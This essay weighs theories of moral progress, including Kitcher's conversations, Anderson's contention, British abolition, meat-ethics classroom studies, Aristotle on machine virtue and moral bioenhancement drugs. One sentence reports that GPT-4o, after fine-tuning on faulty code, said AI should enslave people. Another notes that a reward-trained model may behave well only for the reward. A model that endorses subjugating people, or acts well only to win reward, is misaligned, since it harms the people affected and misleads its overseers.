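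If the machine could work out the right bedtime from sleep records alone, that would be evidence against the epistemic version. The practical version would be less plausible if the staff resented the new rule but kept it for thirty years. Neither result would affect the constitutive version, which is a claim about what counts as progress.

### An ideal conversation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave a detailed account of progress through conversation in *Moral Progress* (2021). He thinks our ancestors invented morality as a "social technology" because people's ability to sympathize with others is limited. In his view, people make moral progress by overcoming the problems they have, and the work has no final goal. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* explains that he denies moral progress consists in discovering truths that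 exist independently of human minds.

In Kitcher's account, moral inquiry starts when somebody resents something that the accepted rules allow. The people affected, or others who represent their perspectives, then discuss it with sympathy for one another and the best information available, looking for a response they would all endorse. A change counts as progress if it would survive every later conversation of this kind. Kitcher thinks this method would have made the abolition of slavery faster and more thorough. He wants conversations about climate change to represent future generations too, and he told Justice Everywhere that France had made a good start with its Citizens' Convention on Climate, a panel of 150 people chosen by lot.

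*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) reads this as a strong form of the constitutive version. It adapts John Rawls's distinction between kinds of fair procedure. A criminal trial is supposed to convict the guilty but sometimes gets the wrong result. A series of fair bets can't, because only the betting determines who ought to end up with the money. On the strong reading, moral progress is like the bets, and a change is progress simply because the right kind of conversation produced it.

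Kitcher, however, says a solution is justified if an ideal conversation *would* endorse it, and he allows a person who has to decide alone to imagine how that conversation would go. A machine that could predict the outcome accurately enough might therefore make moral progress without anybody talking. To rule this out, a defender of the constitutive version has to insist on actual conversation, which is probably what attracts people to that version anyway. If a husband has a machine write the apology he would have reached after a long talk with his wife, she may get exactly the right words, but he still hasn't understood what he did.

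Kitcher also has to explain what happens when nobody complains. In a society where everyone believes that women belong at home, including the women, the subject never comes up. He calls this false consciousness and recommends that societies periodically review their restrictions on particular groups, even when nobody has challenged them. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* objects that he can't consistently give this advice. If conversation is the only standard and nobody has raised a problem, a review has nothing to correct. Kitcher must either accept that people have no duty to make progress until someone complains, or appeal to a standard outside the conversation.

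He could partly answer this by appealing to missing information. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody knew what women were naturally suited to, because nobody had seen them live without severe constraints. A country that has never admitted women to medical school can't find out by discussion how many would enjoy being doctors; it has to admit them first. But a society that finds its restrictions obvious may not realize that it lacks information.

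### Experiments in living and the biases of power

Mill had argued more generally in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different "experiments of living" at their own risk, so that everyone could learn which ways of life were worth adopting. But he did not extend this argument to societies he considered backward, and he worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years.

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, applies the idea to the rules of whole societies. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she points out that people often deliberate carefully about an important decision and then regret it. She thinks they should trust their judgments about imaginary cases even less, and that a moral principle needs a trial in which people live under it and then say whether they can accept the results.

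The countries that ended slavery had to run such a trial, because nobody had settled what free labor would involve. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In each, the freed people contested the terms on which others wanted them to work, and they ended up with more freedom than they would have had under many white abolitionists' principles. In Jamaica, for example, many left the sugar estates to farm their own plots.

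Those abolitionists were on the right side, but they had a limited view of what freedom required. Anderson blames power for much of this kind of error. People who can impose rules on others tend to think everyone finds the rules acceptable, and they seldom hear otherwise. Her example is the Marquis de Condorcet, the French philosopher and mathematician, who demanded immediate equal rights for women and said that slavery violated people's rights. Despite his good principles and unusual skill at reasoning, he proposed to phase slavery out over decades so as not to ruin the slaveholders.

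Anderson's remedy is contention, by which she means protest, disobedience and other action that interferes with the normal working of a rule. Enslaved people kept escaping north, and free workers did not travel south and ask to be enslaved, which contradicted the volumes slaveholders wrote claiming that enslaved people were better off than northern workers. An escape is better evidence than a statement because the person escaping risks so much. Contention also makes the evidence hard to ignore. Southern segregationists, she says, were happy to talk forever, but boycotts and blocked streets cost them money.

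Resistance can't be the whole test, though. Slaveholders in the American South resisted abolition with an army. Their willingness to fight showed that they found abolition unacceptable, not that it was wrong. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) says that we can judge a change by the process that produced it, without assuming our own conclusion. Anderson can reply that contention is a correction for bias, and that the slaveholders' side had always been heard. But people also disagree about who is biased. A planter would have said that abolitionists were sentimental about people they had never met, and it takes some moral judgment to see why his bias was the one that mattered.

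Michele Moody-Adams, a philosopher at Columbia University, doubts that people in unjust societies usually lack the necessary moral ideas. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she argued that they often choose not to know what they could easily find out. She holds that progress in moral belief mostly consists of understanding familiar ideas such as justice more deeply. In *Making Space for Justice* (2022), she treats social movements as a source of this understanding, because they give people new ways to describe and imagine their situation.

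The history of the term "sexual harassment" illustrates her point. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly groped her, and New York State refused her claim for unemployment benefits, saying she had left for personal reasons. When she met other women to discuss it, they found that nearly all of them had similar stories, and in 1975 they chose the term. Each woman already had some of the evidence, but they understood what it meant only by talking to one another. This strengthens the epistemic version, because it means that talking can produce moral knowledge as well as pass it on. It doesn't show that talking is the only way to produce it, since a machine that had read every resignation letter in the country might also have noticed the pattern, if the women had felt able to write down their real reasons.

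### How Britain abolished slavery

British abolition is the best-documented case for testing these ideas. People had criticized slavery for centuries, and enslaved people had always resisted it, but the historian Christopher Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that no lasting and successful campaign against it existed anywhere before the British one. He infers that abolition was far from inevitable. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces the campaign's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which gave rise to new political, moral and cultural values. He argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the timing was partly due to the two sides in the war accusing each other of hypocrisy about liberty, which made opposing the slave trade a way for Britain to recover its moral standing.

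Arguments alone had achieved little. John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", was a religious man who captained slave ships. He knew the Golden Rule and had seen what happened below deck, but for years he did not apply the rule to what he saw. According to *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which discusses a lecture by Anderson, he had no scruples about the trade at the time and looked back on it with horror only once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

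Testimony helped other people do so. Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, who had both been enslaved, published books against slavery in 1787 and 1789, and Equiano toured Britain with his. Campaigners also sent every member of Parliament a description of the slave ships, which New Histories' *What Role Did Ordinary Brits Play in the Abolition of Slavery?* says carried as many as 600 captives. Equiano could tell readers what the voyage was like for a captive, which no shipowner could have done.

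Petitions turned this concern into political pressure. The 1788 petitions gathered more than 100,000 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*. Thomas Clarkson, who organized much of the campaign, traveled over 35,000 miles around Britain. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* reports that 10,639 people signed in Manchester, more than a fifth of the town. Signing often followed a public discussion. *A microhistory of British anti-slavery petitioning* (Huzzey, 2019) studies one town where residents collected signatures to ask the mayor to call a meeting, which could then launch a petition to Parliament.

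UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* describes how the planters, merchants and shipowners fought back with their own petitions. In 1791 the House of Commons rejected abolition of the slave trade by 163 votes to 88. It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* counts 519 petitions for abolition the following year, including 185 from Scotland. Some 400,000 people signed. The Commons then voted for gradual abolition, but the Lords postponed it.

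Popular support could also backfire. After the French Revolution, ministers were nervous about large numbers of working people making political demands, and the campaign lost ground for more than a decade. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 without a petition campaign on the scale of 1792. Abolitionists had prepared the way with an act of 1806 that stopped British ships from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies. They presented it largely as a way of hurting France in the war, which allowed many to vote for it without caring about the people on the ships.

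The trade was now illegal, but slavery continued in the colonies for another generation. Enslaved people had already ended it in Saint-Domingue, where they defeated the French and founded Haiti in 1804. Their success frightened slaveholders elsewhere and may have made some British politicians more cautious at first. In Jamaica, tens of thousands rebelled at the end of 1831, and the authorities killed hundreds of them. The rebellion made slavery look costly to maintain, and the brutal response turned more of the British public against the planters.

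Well over a million people petitioned against slavery in 1833. The Liberator's *Anti-Slavery Petitions in England* describes one petition with the names of 179,000 women, none of whom could vote in parliamentary elections. The electoral reform of 1832 had also removed some of the seats that the West Indian planters relied on. Parliament passed the Emancipation Act in the summer of 1833. It gave the slaveholders £20 million, about two-fifths of the government's annual spending, and gave the enslaved people nothing. Most of them had to keep working for their owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

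Historians disagree about how much economic interests explain Britain's abolition of slavery. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once it became less useful to British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still profitable and growing when Parliament abolished the slave trade. The planters' long resistance, and the price Parliament paid to end slavery, fit Drescher's account better. But economic change may have helped by creating manufacturing towns like Manchester, whose residents had no direct stake in the plantations.

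Abolition supports the epistemic version fairly well. Those who lived under slavery showed others what it was like through their books, escapes and revolts, and Newton's case suggests how easily even an eyewitness could miss it. But the process was nothing like the conversation Kitcher describes. The people most affected had no vote, and no one with an interest in the trade treated them with the sympathy he requires. One of the commentators in Kitcher's book objects that much moral progress has been "a history of power". Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, finds both conversation and power too simple as explanations, since people on each side often change their habits during a conflict without either winning an argument or surrendering. Kitcher can accept all this as history and still say that a better conversation would have freed people sooner.

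Abolition counts against the simplest form of the practical version. Planters did not accept emancipation, but it lasted. Slavery didn't return to the American South either, though an army had imposed emancipation there. But after federal troops withdrew in 1877, white southerners took the vote away from most Black citizens and enforced segregation for generations. An engineered change may be most likely to last when violations are easy to see. A court can easily tell whether one man legally owns another, but it's much harder to check every vote, job offer and arrest for fairness.

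### Security and the moral limit

Buchanan and Powell offer a theory of why people sometimes extend their moral concern to outsiders and sometimes withdraw it. They are answering writers they call evoconservatives, who argue that morality evolved because it helped groups compete, so concern for strangers goes against human nature and can't spread very far. Buchanan and Powell reply that this doesn't explain the inclusion that has already happened.

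Buchanan and Powell think people inherited a flexible response to their surroundings. Similarly, some species of water flea grow spines or helmets when they detect chemicals from predators and save the effort when they don't. For most of human prehistory, strangers could bring disease or violence, and people who grew up amid such dangers did well to distrust outsiders. People who are safe, healthy and reasonably well off can be more generous. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good". They add that people can lose it again if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe that they have. A politician can thus make people more tribal merely by convincing them that foreigners carry disease.

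If this is right, Dietrich was wrong to infer a moral limit from humanity's record, because people who behaved tribally in dangerous conditions might behave differently in safe ones. But there could still be a limit, since safer conditions might improve people's behavior only up to a point.

The abolition campaign's history only roughly fits the theory. The movement lost ground in the 1790s when revolution and war frightened the government, as the theory predicts. But Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 while Britain was still at war with Napoleon. And many rich, secure people owned slaves, so security alone can't be enough. Buchanan and Powell could reply that their theory concerns what becomes common and stable across a society, not what every comfortable person believes. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test against any single case.

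Under the theory, machines could help with moral progress even if the transfer claim is false. Machines that ended hunger and epidemics could make it easier for people to care about outsiders, without deciding any moral question for them. People would still have to care about outsiders themselves, and the slaveholders' example suggests that some wouldn't.

### Progress without deliberation

Peter Singer gives solitary reasoning a larger role than Anderson does. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compared reason to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. A woman who defends her conduct to her tribe has to give reasons that don't depend on who she is, and she may then notice that the same reasons apply to other tribes. Singer had already applied this reasoning to animals in *Animal Liberation* (1975), and the European Union has since banned barren cages for laying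 hens.

Hens can't take part in a discussion, which is a problem for the epistemic version if it requires victims to do so, but not if it needs only evidence from them. Researchers have tested how narrow a gap a hen will squeeze through to reach a nest when she is about to lay, which gives some evidence of how much the nest matters to her. Animals also show why contention can't be necessary for all moral progress. Future generations can't provide even behavioural evidence, so anyone who wants to protect them has to reason on their behalf.

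Michael Huemer's realist explanation counts mainly against the strong constitutive version. In "A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics" (2016), he points out that very different societies have moved in the same liberal direction over the past few centuries, away from slavery, torture and wars of conquest. He thinks the best explanation is that societies are getting closer to independent moral truths, as the people who see those truths first persuade the rest. If he is right, conversation is like the trial, a useful method that can reach the wrong answer, and a machine might also be able to see moral truths before most people do.

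But liberal countries have also been rich and powerful, and other countries may have copied or obeyed them for that reason. Britain, for instance, used its navy to stop other nations' slave ships. Convergence is strong evidence only to the extent that societies reached the same view independently.

In *The Honor Code* (2010), Kwame Anthony Appiah emphasizes the role of honor in moral change. He points out that the arguments against dueling, footbinding and Atlantic slavery were familiar long before people gave these practices up. In China, critics had objected for centuries to binding girls' feet, which broke the bones and left many women barely able to walk. The practice collapsed within about a generation, starting around 1900, after reformers persuaded educated families that it made China look ridiculous to the world. This counts against the epistemic version, because people already had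 plenty of evidence that binding hurt.

It also makes the constitutive version less plausible as a description of how people improve. A father who stopped binding his daughter's feet because foreigners were laughing hadn't necessarily understood anything about her. The practical version is more plausible. Parents had feared that a daughter with natural feet would never find a husband, so reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each family could stop safely because it knew others had agreed to stop too.

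War and technology can change what people do before a moral debate is settled. Kellogg describes how American women entered the workforce in large numbers towards the end of the First World War, which made it harder to claim that they were too delicate to vote. They gained a constitutional right to vote in 1920. The contraceptive pill may have had a similar effect on careers. Women's share of first-year law students in the United States rose from 10% in 1970 to 36% in 1980. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argued in 2002 that the pill was an important reason, because it let young women plan for long training. Caitlin Myers found in 2017 that access to abortion did more than the pill to delay marriage and motherhood.

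These cases count against the practical version if it says that people must accept a change before it happens. Many people accepted women lawyers only after meeting some. However, the cases support Anderson and Mill more than they seem to, because each was in effect an unplanned experiment in living. Moral argument also played a part. Suffragists had spent decades preparing people to draw the right conclusion from women's war work, and two campaigners for women's rights, Margaret Sanger and Katharine McCormick, got the research for the pill started and paid for much of it.

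### Does discussing meat change what people eat?

Historical cases can't show what would have happened without the discussion, but an experiment can come closer. In a 2020 study, students bought fewer meals with meat after studying the ethics of eating it. But about half of them had at least started an optional film with footage of factory farms, and all their teaching assistants were vegetarians. Either could have caused the effect. Schwitzgebel writes in *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021) that he had expected no effect and worried that the result was a fluke.

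The researchers therefore ran it again at the same university with mostly non-vegetarian assistants. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, had 730 students read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and attend a 50-minute class discussion. Half of the classes began with the film. The share of students who agreed that eating such meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference. The researchers also had campus food receipts for 113 of these students and for 226 others who hadn't taken the courses. The students didn't know anyone would look at their purchases.

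| | Purchases containing meat, before | Purchases containing meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading, discussion and film** | 30% | 21% |
| **Reading and discussion** | 30% | 25% |
| **No instruction** | 31% | 30% |

The drop without the film is barely statistically significant. For purchases of $4.99 or more, which were more often full meals, the drop was from 50% to 47%, which could easily be chance. The researchers had hoped for receipts from more than twice as many students. Still, the overall result matches the first study, and students whose assistants ate meat cut down about as much as those whose assistants didn't.

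The experiment modestly supports the practical version, because some people acted on an argument they had discussed. But the change may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar study at Occidental College, in which students heard about the effects of meat on health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. Accepting a view also didn't guarantee acting on it. Among students in the replication who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, 20% of purchases still included meat, compared with 26% for the others.

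It's also unclear how much the discussion contributed, because no group read the article without discussing it. In an experiment reported in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), British students watched a video and then chose a meal for a formal dinner. About 20% of those who saw a video about the environment or the ethics of animal farming chose the plant-based meal, compared with none of those who saw an unrelated video. More generally, *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* reviewed the most rigorous trials of ways to change diets and concluded that no method was well validated. However, Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that two outside evaluators were mostly critical of that review.

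Discussion may also work through conformity. At the end of each class in the replication, the assistant left the room and students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student stood up and said they would pledge, and that others then seemed to follow. The students who followed may have been more like the families in the footbinding societies than like the participants in Kitcher's conversation.

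A canteen that took meat off the menu would have cut its meat sales to zero on the first day, but students who wanted a burger would have gone elsewhere. The experiment didn't compare persuasion with a ban like this, so it can't show which would have saved more animals.

### Must the deliberation be human?

Only humans voted on the slave trade in 1792, and they produced a plan for gradual abolition that the Lords then shelved. The enslaved people on the ships and plantations had no part in the debate. The epistemic version therefore supports including those affected, or at least evidence from them, more than it supports keeping the decision in human hands. A machine with no financial interest in sugar estates might have listened to Equiano more fairly than many members of Parliament did. It could also help people deliberate among themselves.

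But the people affected also need a way to make decision-makers pay attention. Jamaican planters couldn't ignore a rebellion, because they depended on the rebels' labor, and a bus company can't ignore a boycott for long. A machine that ran the farms and factories without human workers wouldn't depend on people in this way, and everything would keep running if they walked out. Those who accept Anderson's account should therefore want the machine to consult everyone, but also want people to keep a power to refuse that works even when nobody needs their labor.

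The constitutive version requires human participation, because nobody can understand something on another person's behalf. It allows machines to join the conversation, and it leaves open how much the understanding is worth compared with other goods. Suppose a machine could have freed everyone enslaved in the British colonies in 1792, while the British public learned nothing. A woman on a Jamaican estate would hardly have chosen to wait until 1838 so that people in Manchester could improve their moral understanding. But after being freed, she would still have had to negotiate with her former owner over her pay and whether she could leave, and she would have known things about both that the machine did not.

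## Can good character be manufactured?

Aristotle thought that people have to acquire good character by practice. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, he says that people become just by doing just things, much as they learn the lyre by playing it, a process called habituation. For example, a boy first shares his figs because his father tells him to. After some years he shares them because he sees that his friend is hungry, and he enjoys doing it. By then practice has made him generous, which a lecture could not have done.

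Aristotle also distinguished making (*poiesis*) from acting (*praxis*). Making aims at a product separate from the activity, so a carpenter who hates his work can still make an excellent chair. Acting well is its own aim and depends partly on the person's state of mind. Aristotle says a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and does it from a firm character. A politician who gives money to a hospital for publicity has helped the hospital but has not been generous.

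### Could a machine be virtuous?

*A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) uses this distinction to argue that machines cannot be moral agents. Sison and Redín argue that machines only make things. A programmer sets a machine's goal, the machine finds the means, and people judge the machine by its results. Some writers on machine ethics call a cash machine "implicitly ethical" because it hands out the right amount, but Sison and Redín call it merely reliable. For Aristotle, an act is voluntary only if it comes from the agent's own desire and knowledge, and Sison and Redín think machines have neither.

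They are surely right about the cash machine, but people also get many of their goals from outside, as the boy got his from his father. Sison and Redín answer that living things have an inner source of movement, which Aristotle called the soul, and that machines don't. Their argument then depends more on being alive than on the difference between making and acting, and they admit that the soul is "empirically unverifiable". They also say that a machine can't depart from its algorithm. That point is less useful for current AI models, which learn most of their behavior from examples. GPT-4o, for example, said that AI should enslave people after researchers trained it on faulty code, though they never told it to say so.

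Suppose a factory could copy, atom for atom, a woman who has spent forty years becoming honest. An hour later, the copy finds a wallet. She knows what it is, wants to return it because it belongs to someone else, and would do the same tomorrow, so she seems to meet all three of Aristotle's conditions. She deserves no credit for the forty years of resisting temptation, because she didn't live through them. This suggests that habituation explains how people become virtuous but isn't part of what virtue is. If so, Aristotle's account allows virtue to be built, even though it rules out unearned credit.

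The example is easy, though, because somebody else had already done the practicing. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for, takes long experience. He warned that people who are kind or bold from birth can do harm without it, just as a powerful man who can't see falls harder. A designer who built sympathy into a machine might give it only that kind of inborn trait, without the wisdom. Training a model by rewarding thousands of its answers is more like the father's method than the carpenter's, but nobody can reliably tell whether the model still acts well only for the reward, like a child who shares figs for praise.

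### Improving people with medicine

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and they don't feel a thousand times as much for a thousand victims as for one. This mattered less when an angry man could kill only a few neighbors. Now a small group could kill millions with an engineered virus, and billions of people can damage the climate without meaning to. Persson and Savulescu think that moral education may not be enough, and that researchers should look for drugs or genetic treatments that strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice, an approach they call moral bioenhancement.

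In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist John Harris (2010) quotes an earlier version of their argument. They argued that a large population will always contain a few people who want to cause mass death, and that scientific progress makes this easier for them. Making people cleverer would speed up that progress and add to the danger until people had also become more moral. They thought a treatment to make people more moral should be compulsory if it was safe and effective.

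Harris objects that such a treatment could only reduce malevolence, while the argument requires eliminating it. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if he had one. In a world of eight billion, that is 8,000 people, and a treatment that worked on nine in ten of them would leave 800. It also wouldn't stop a well-meaning technician from letting a virus escape by mistake. These are good objections to relying on bioenhancement to stop lone killers, but they matter less for climate change, where a modest increase in most people's concern for strangers might change how they vote.

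Harris also denies that it is easier to do great harm than great good. Persson and Savulescu had cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, most of them within minutes. Harris responds with Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 helped overpower a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. But Schuringa could save those people only because someone was trying to kill them, and a killer doesn't have to wait for such an opportunity. Vaccination is a better example, because it eradicated smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions. Harris concludes that delaying science until people are morally better would itself lead to many deaths.

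The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) raises a different problem. If people are as bad as supporters of moral enhancement claim, bad people would have to run the program. Those who hope to build virtuous machines face the same problem. They could still succeed, since people often write rules that are better than their habits. A heavy drinker, for example, can vote for a tax on whisky. But compulsory treatment would give its designers far more power over others than a whisky tax does.

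### The freedom to do wrong

Harris takes his best-known objection from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if people can't choose to do wrong, then doing right isn't a choice either, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must." He also doubts that any treatment could remove only the bad emotions. A drug that made people less hostile to other races might also weaken their anger at someone who had tortured a friend.

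In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply that knowing what is right often isn't enough. A man may believe he should give to famine relief but buy a boat instead, because his sympathy for the starving is weaker than his desire for the boat. Strengthening his sympathy would make him more likely to do what he already thinks he should. They want people to feel more sympathy when there is reason to, not regardless of the facts. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Thomas Douglas (2013) likewise argues that a treatment that reduces bias or temptation needn't reduce anyone's freedom.

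This is a good answer if the man with the boat asks for the treatment. It is much less convincing if the treatment is compulsory, because someone else then decides which of his desires are temptations.

### The God Machine

In a 2012 paper in *The Monist*, Savulescu and Persson used a thought experiment to ask how much the freedom to do wrong is worth. They imagine a computer, the God Machine, that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds. It intervenes only when someone is about to commit a grave wrong, such as murder, torture or rape. The person then changes their mind or forgets the idea, without noticing the intervention. The machine doesn't stop petty theft, because Savulescu and Persson consider interference bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse.

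Most people never try to murder anyone, so the machine would leave them alone. Persson and Savulescu argue that these people would deserve as much praise as they do now, because they would be acting for the same reasons. They follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1969 that someone can be responsible for a choice even if an unused mechanism would have stopped her from choosing anything else. Harris compares such a person to someone in a room who doesn't know the door is locked, and says she isn't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but say she stays freely if she stays because she wants to.

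Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, suggests that Harris has a more demanding idea of responsibility, which requires people's choices to make a real difference to what happens. With the God Machine running, nobody gets murdered whatever anyone chooses. That is a kind of loss, but potential victims should hardly have to suffer to prevent it. Persson and Savulescu quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why people must know good and evil "when it costs so much". His example is a little girl whose parents torture her.

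Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, points out that people would know about the machine, and doubts that they could then justifiably praise anyone, including themselves, for not committing grave wrongs. Suppose a man picks up a knife during a quarrel with his wife and then puts it down. Neither of them can tell whether he thought better of it or the machine changed his mind. He might have decided every night for a year to kill her. She is safe from murder, but she has lost the evidence that would have given her reason to leave him. The machine could solve this by showing her a record of its interventions, although he might then be afraid even to imagine killing her.

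Whether this world has made moral progress depends on which of the term's four meanings we use. Conduct has improved enormously in the most important respect, though the man can still bully his wife in any way the machine allows. His moral beliefs may be unchanged, because the machine changes his decision and not the belief behind it. His concern for her needn't have grown either. Buchanan and Powell would expect concern to spread among people who feel safer, but people might also think less about cruelty if they never saw its worst forms. Persson and Savulescu themselves say the machine isn't moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. This brings them close to Harris's *Moral Blindness* (2016), which argues that being good means choosing, for reasons, not to do wrong, rather than "simply happening to do no evil".

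Institutions are the hardest of the four to judge. Harris asks who could challenge the machine, and Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of acts the machine prevents. But killing and torturing innocent people would stay on the list permanently, and the machine would stop assembly members from voting to remove either act. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing to Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

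Suppose the British Parliament had written the list in 1780. It would probably have included the murder of planters but not the flogging of slaves, which was legal. If the machine had operated in Saint-Domingue, it would have stopped the uprising there at the first killing. But if the list had covered the torture of anyone, slavery might have collapsed within months, because slaveholders relied on torture to make people work. The result would have depended on what Parliament counted as torture, and if the list was permanent, nobody could have corrected Parliament's mistakes.

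### What drugs have done

Real drugs are much cruder than the God Machine. The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone that affects social behavior. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues gave men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo and had them play a trust game, in which an investor decides how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenters triple that amount, and the stranger decides how much to send back. Thirteen of the 29 investors given oxytocin sent the maximum, compared with six of the 29 given the placebo.

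Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (2022) cites a review that counted six failed replications by 2015. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (2015), Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues used a different test, in which people wrote down confidential information, put it in an envelope, and could leave the envelope open, close it or seal it. An earlier study had found a very large effect of oxytocin, but Lane and colleagues found no significant effect in either of two attempts.

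Fehr then joined Carolyn Declerck and others in a much larger study, whose main hypothesis and analysis they registered in advance. The University of Antwerp's *What makes us trust another person?* reports that half of the 677 men received oxytocin and half a placebo, and that some of them met and talked before the game while others never saw each other. In 2020 the team concluded that the simple hypothesis that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

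However, that data suggested that oxytocin might affect men who were not very trusting to begin with. Fehr, Declerck and two colleagues tested this in a study published in August 2026. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* reports that among 359 such men, those given oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to a stranger than those given a placebo. Adding men from an earlier study brought the total to 578 and the effect to almost 17%. The 15% is probably the better guide, because the researchers had predicted it before collecting the data.

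Even if this result holds up, trusting others isn't the same as being good. An investor who sends all his money to a swindler has made a mistake, and it is mainly the stranger who shows virtue in this game, by returning a fair share. In the 2005 experiment, oxytocin didn't make strangers return more. It may not reliably make people generous either. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which oxytocin increased donations among people who had faced more adversity as children but reduced them among others.

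Drugs that act on serotonin, another chemical messenger in the brain, have produced results that look more like morality. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) had 175 healthy people trade off money against painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. According to University College London, people on a placebo gave up about 35p to spare themselves a shock and 44p to spare the stranger one. People who had taken citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin activity, gave up 60p and 73p.

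The people who took citalopram became more averse to their own pain by about the same proportion as to the stranger's, so the drug seems to have made them dislike harm in general without making them care more about others relative to themselves. The placebo group valued sparing the stranger about a quarter more than sparing themselves, and the citalopram group about a fifth more. Levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease that raises dopamine, removed this extra concern for the stranger, so it may so far be easier to make people more selfish with a pill than to make them less selfish.

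In an earlier experiment, citalopram made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* (2024) found a similar effect of oxytocin in a trial with 180 adults. Those given oxytocin also felt more guilt and shame about intentional harm. Many Kantians would count this reluctance to harm as an improvement, but a utilitarian might call it a side effect. Harris and his colleague Sarah Chan worried that someone on citalopram might not have tackled the bomber as Schuringa did. *Normal Human Variation* answers that the other passengers stayed in their seats because they were afraid, not because they thought tackling him was wrong, and that the citalopram experiment concerned harm to innocent people.

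The effect of lowering serotonin is just as hard to classify. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* describes an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. People with lowered serotonin rejected more offers. That could be spite, or it could be the kind of refusal to tolerate unfairness that abolitionists needed. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, argues that calling such effects "moral enhancement" assumes a disputed view of what it is to act morally. He says the reasoning behind that label would also imply that alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can make people more moral.

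These experiments mostly tested a single dose and measured its effects the same day, so they can't show that a drug changes character. Persson and Savulescu conceded in 2012 that nobody had found a sufficiently precise treatment and that perhaps nobody ever would. Researchers have since turned to other drugs. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to review the ethical arguments for and against using psychedelics for moral enhancement.

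### Laws and schools

Harris thinks people already have methods of moral enhancement that work. He says racism has declined dramatically over the past century because of education, public disapproval, greater knowledge and legislation, without the use of drugs. But people design laws and school curriculums too, often to precise specifications. Even Aristotle's account of cultivated virtue had a place for designers, because he thought that lawmakers make citizens good by training their habits.

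The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 required restaurants to serve Black customers. Some owners obeyed only because they were afraid of being sued. But they and their customers got used to eating in the same room, and their children grew up thinking it was normal. The law worked a little like the father who told his son to share. People could still argue about it, break it or campaign to repeal it. Persson and Savulescu compare the God Machine to the law, but they acknowledge that the machine goes further, because people couldn't disobey it. That difference matters most when the law is wrong. The Black students who sat down at whites-only lunch counters in 1960 were able to challenge segregation because they could disobey.

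Whether a method acts directly on the brain is therefore a poor test of whether it is acceptable. The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that interventions inside and outside the head deserve the same treatment when the same reasons apply to both, which Pugh calls the parity principle. A school that makes six-year-olds chant slogans about the enemy bypasses their judgment more thoroughly than a mild sedative would. A drug can also support someone's judgment; for example, a man who loses his temper with his teenage daughter might take one because he wants to hear her out.

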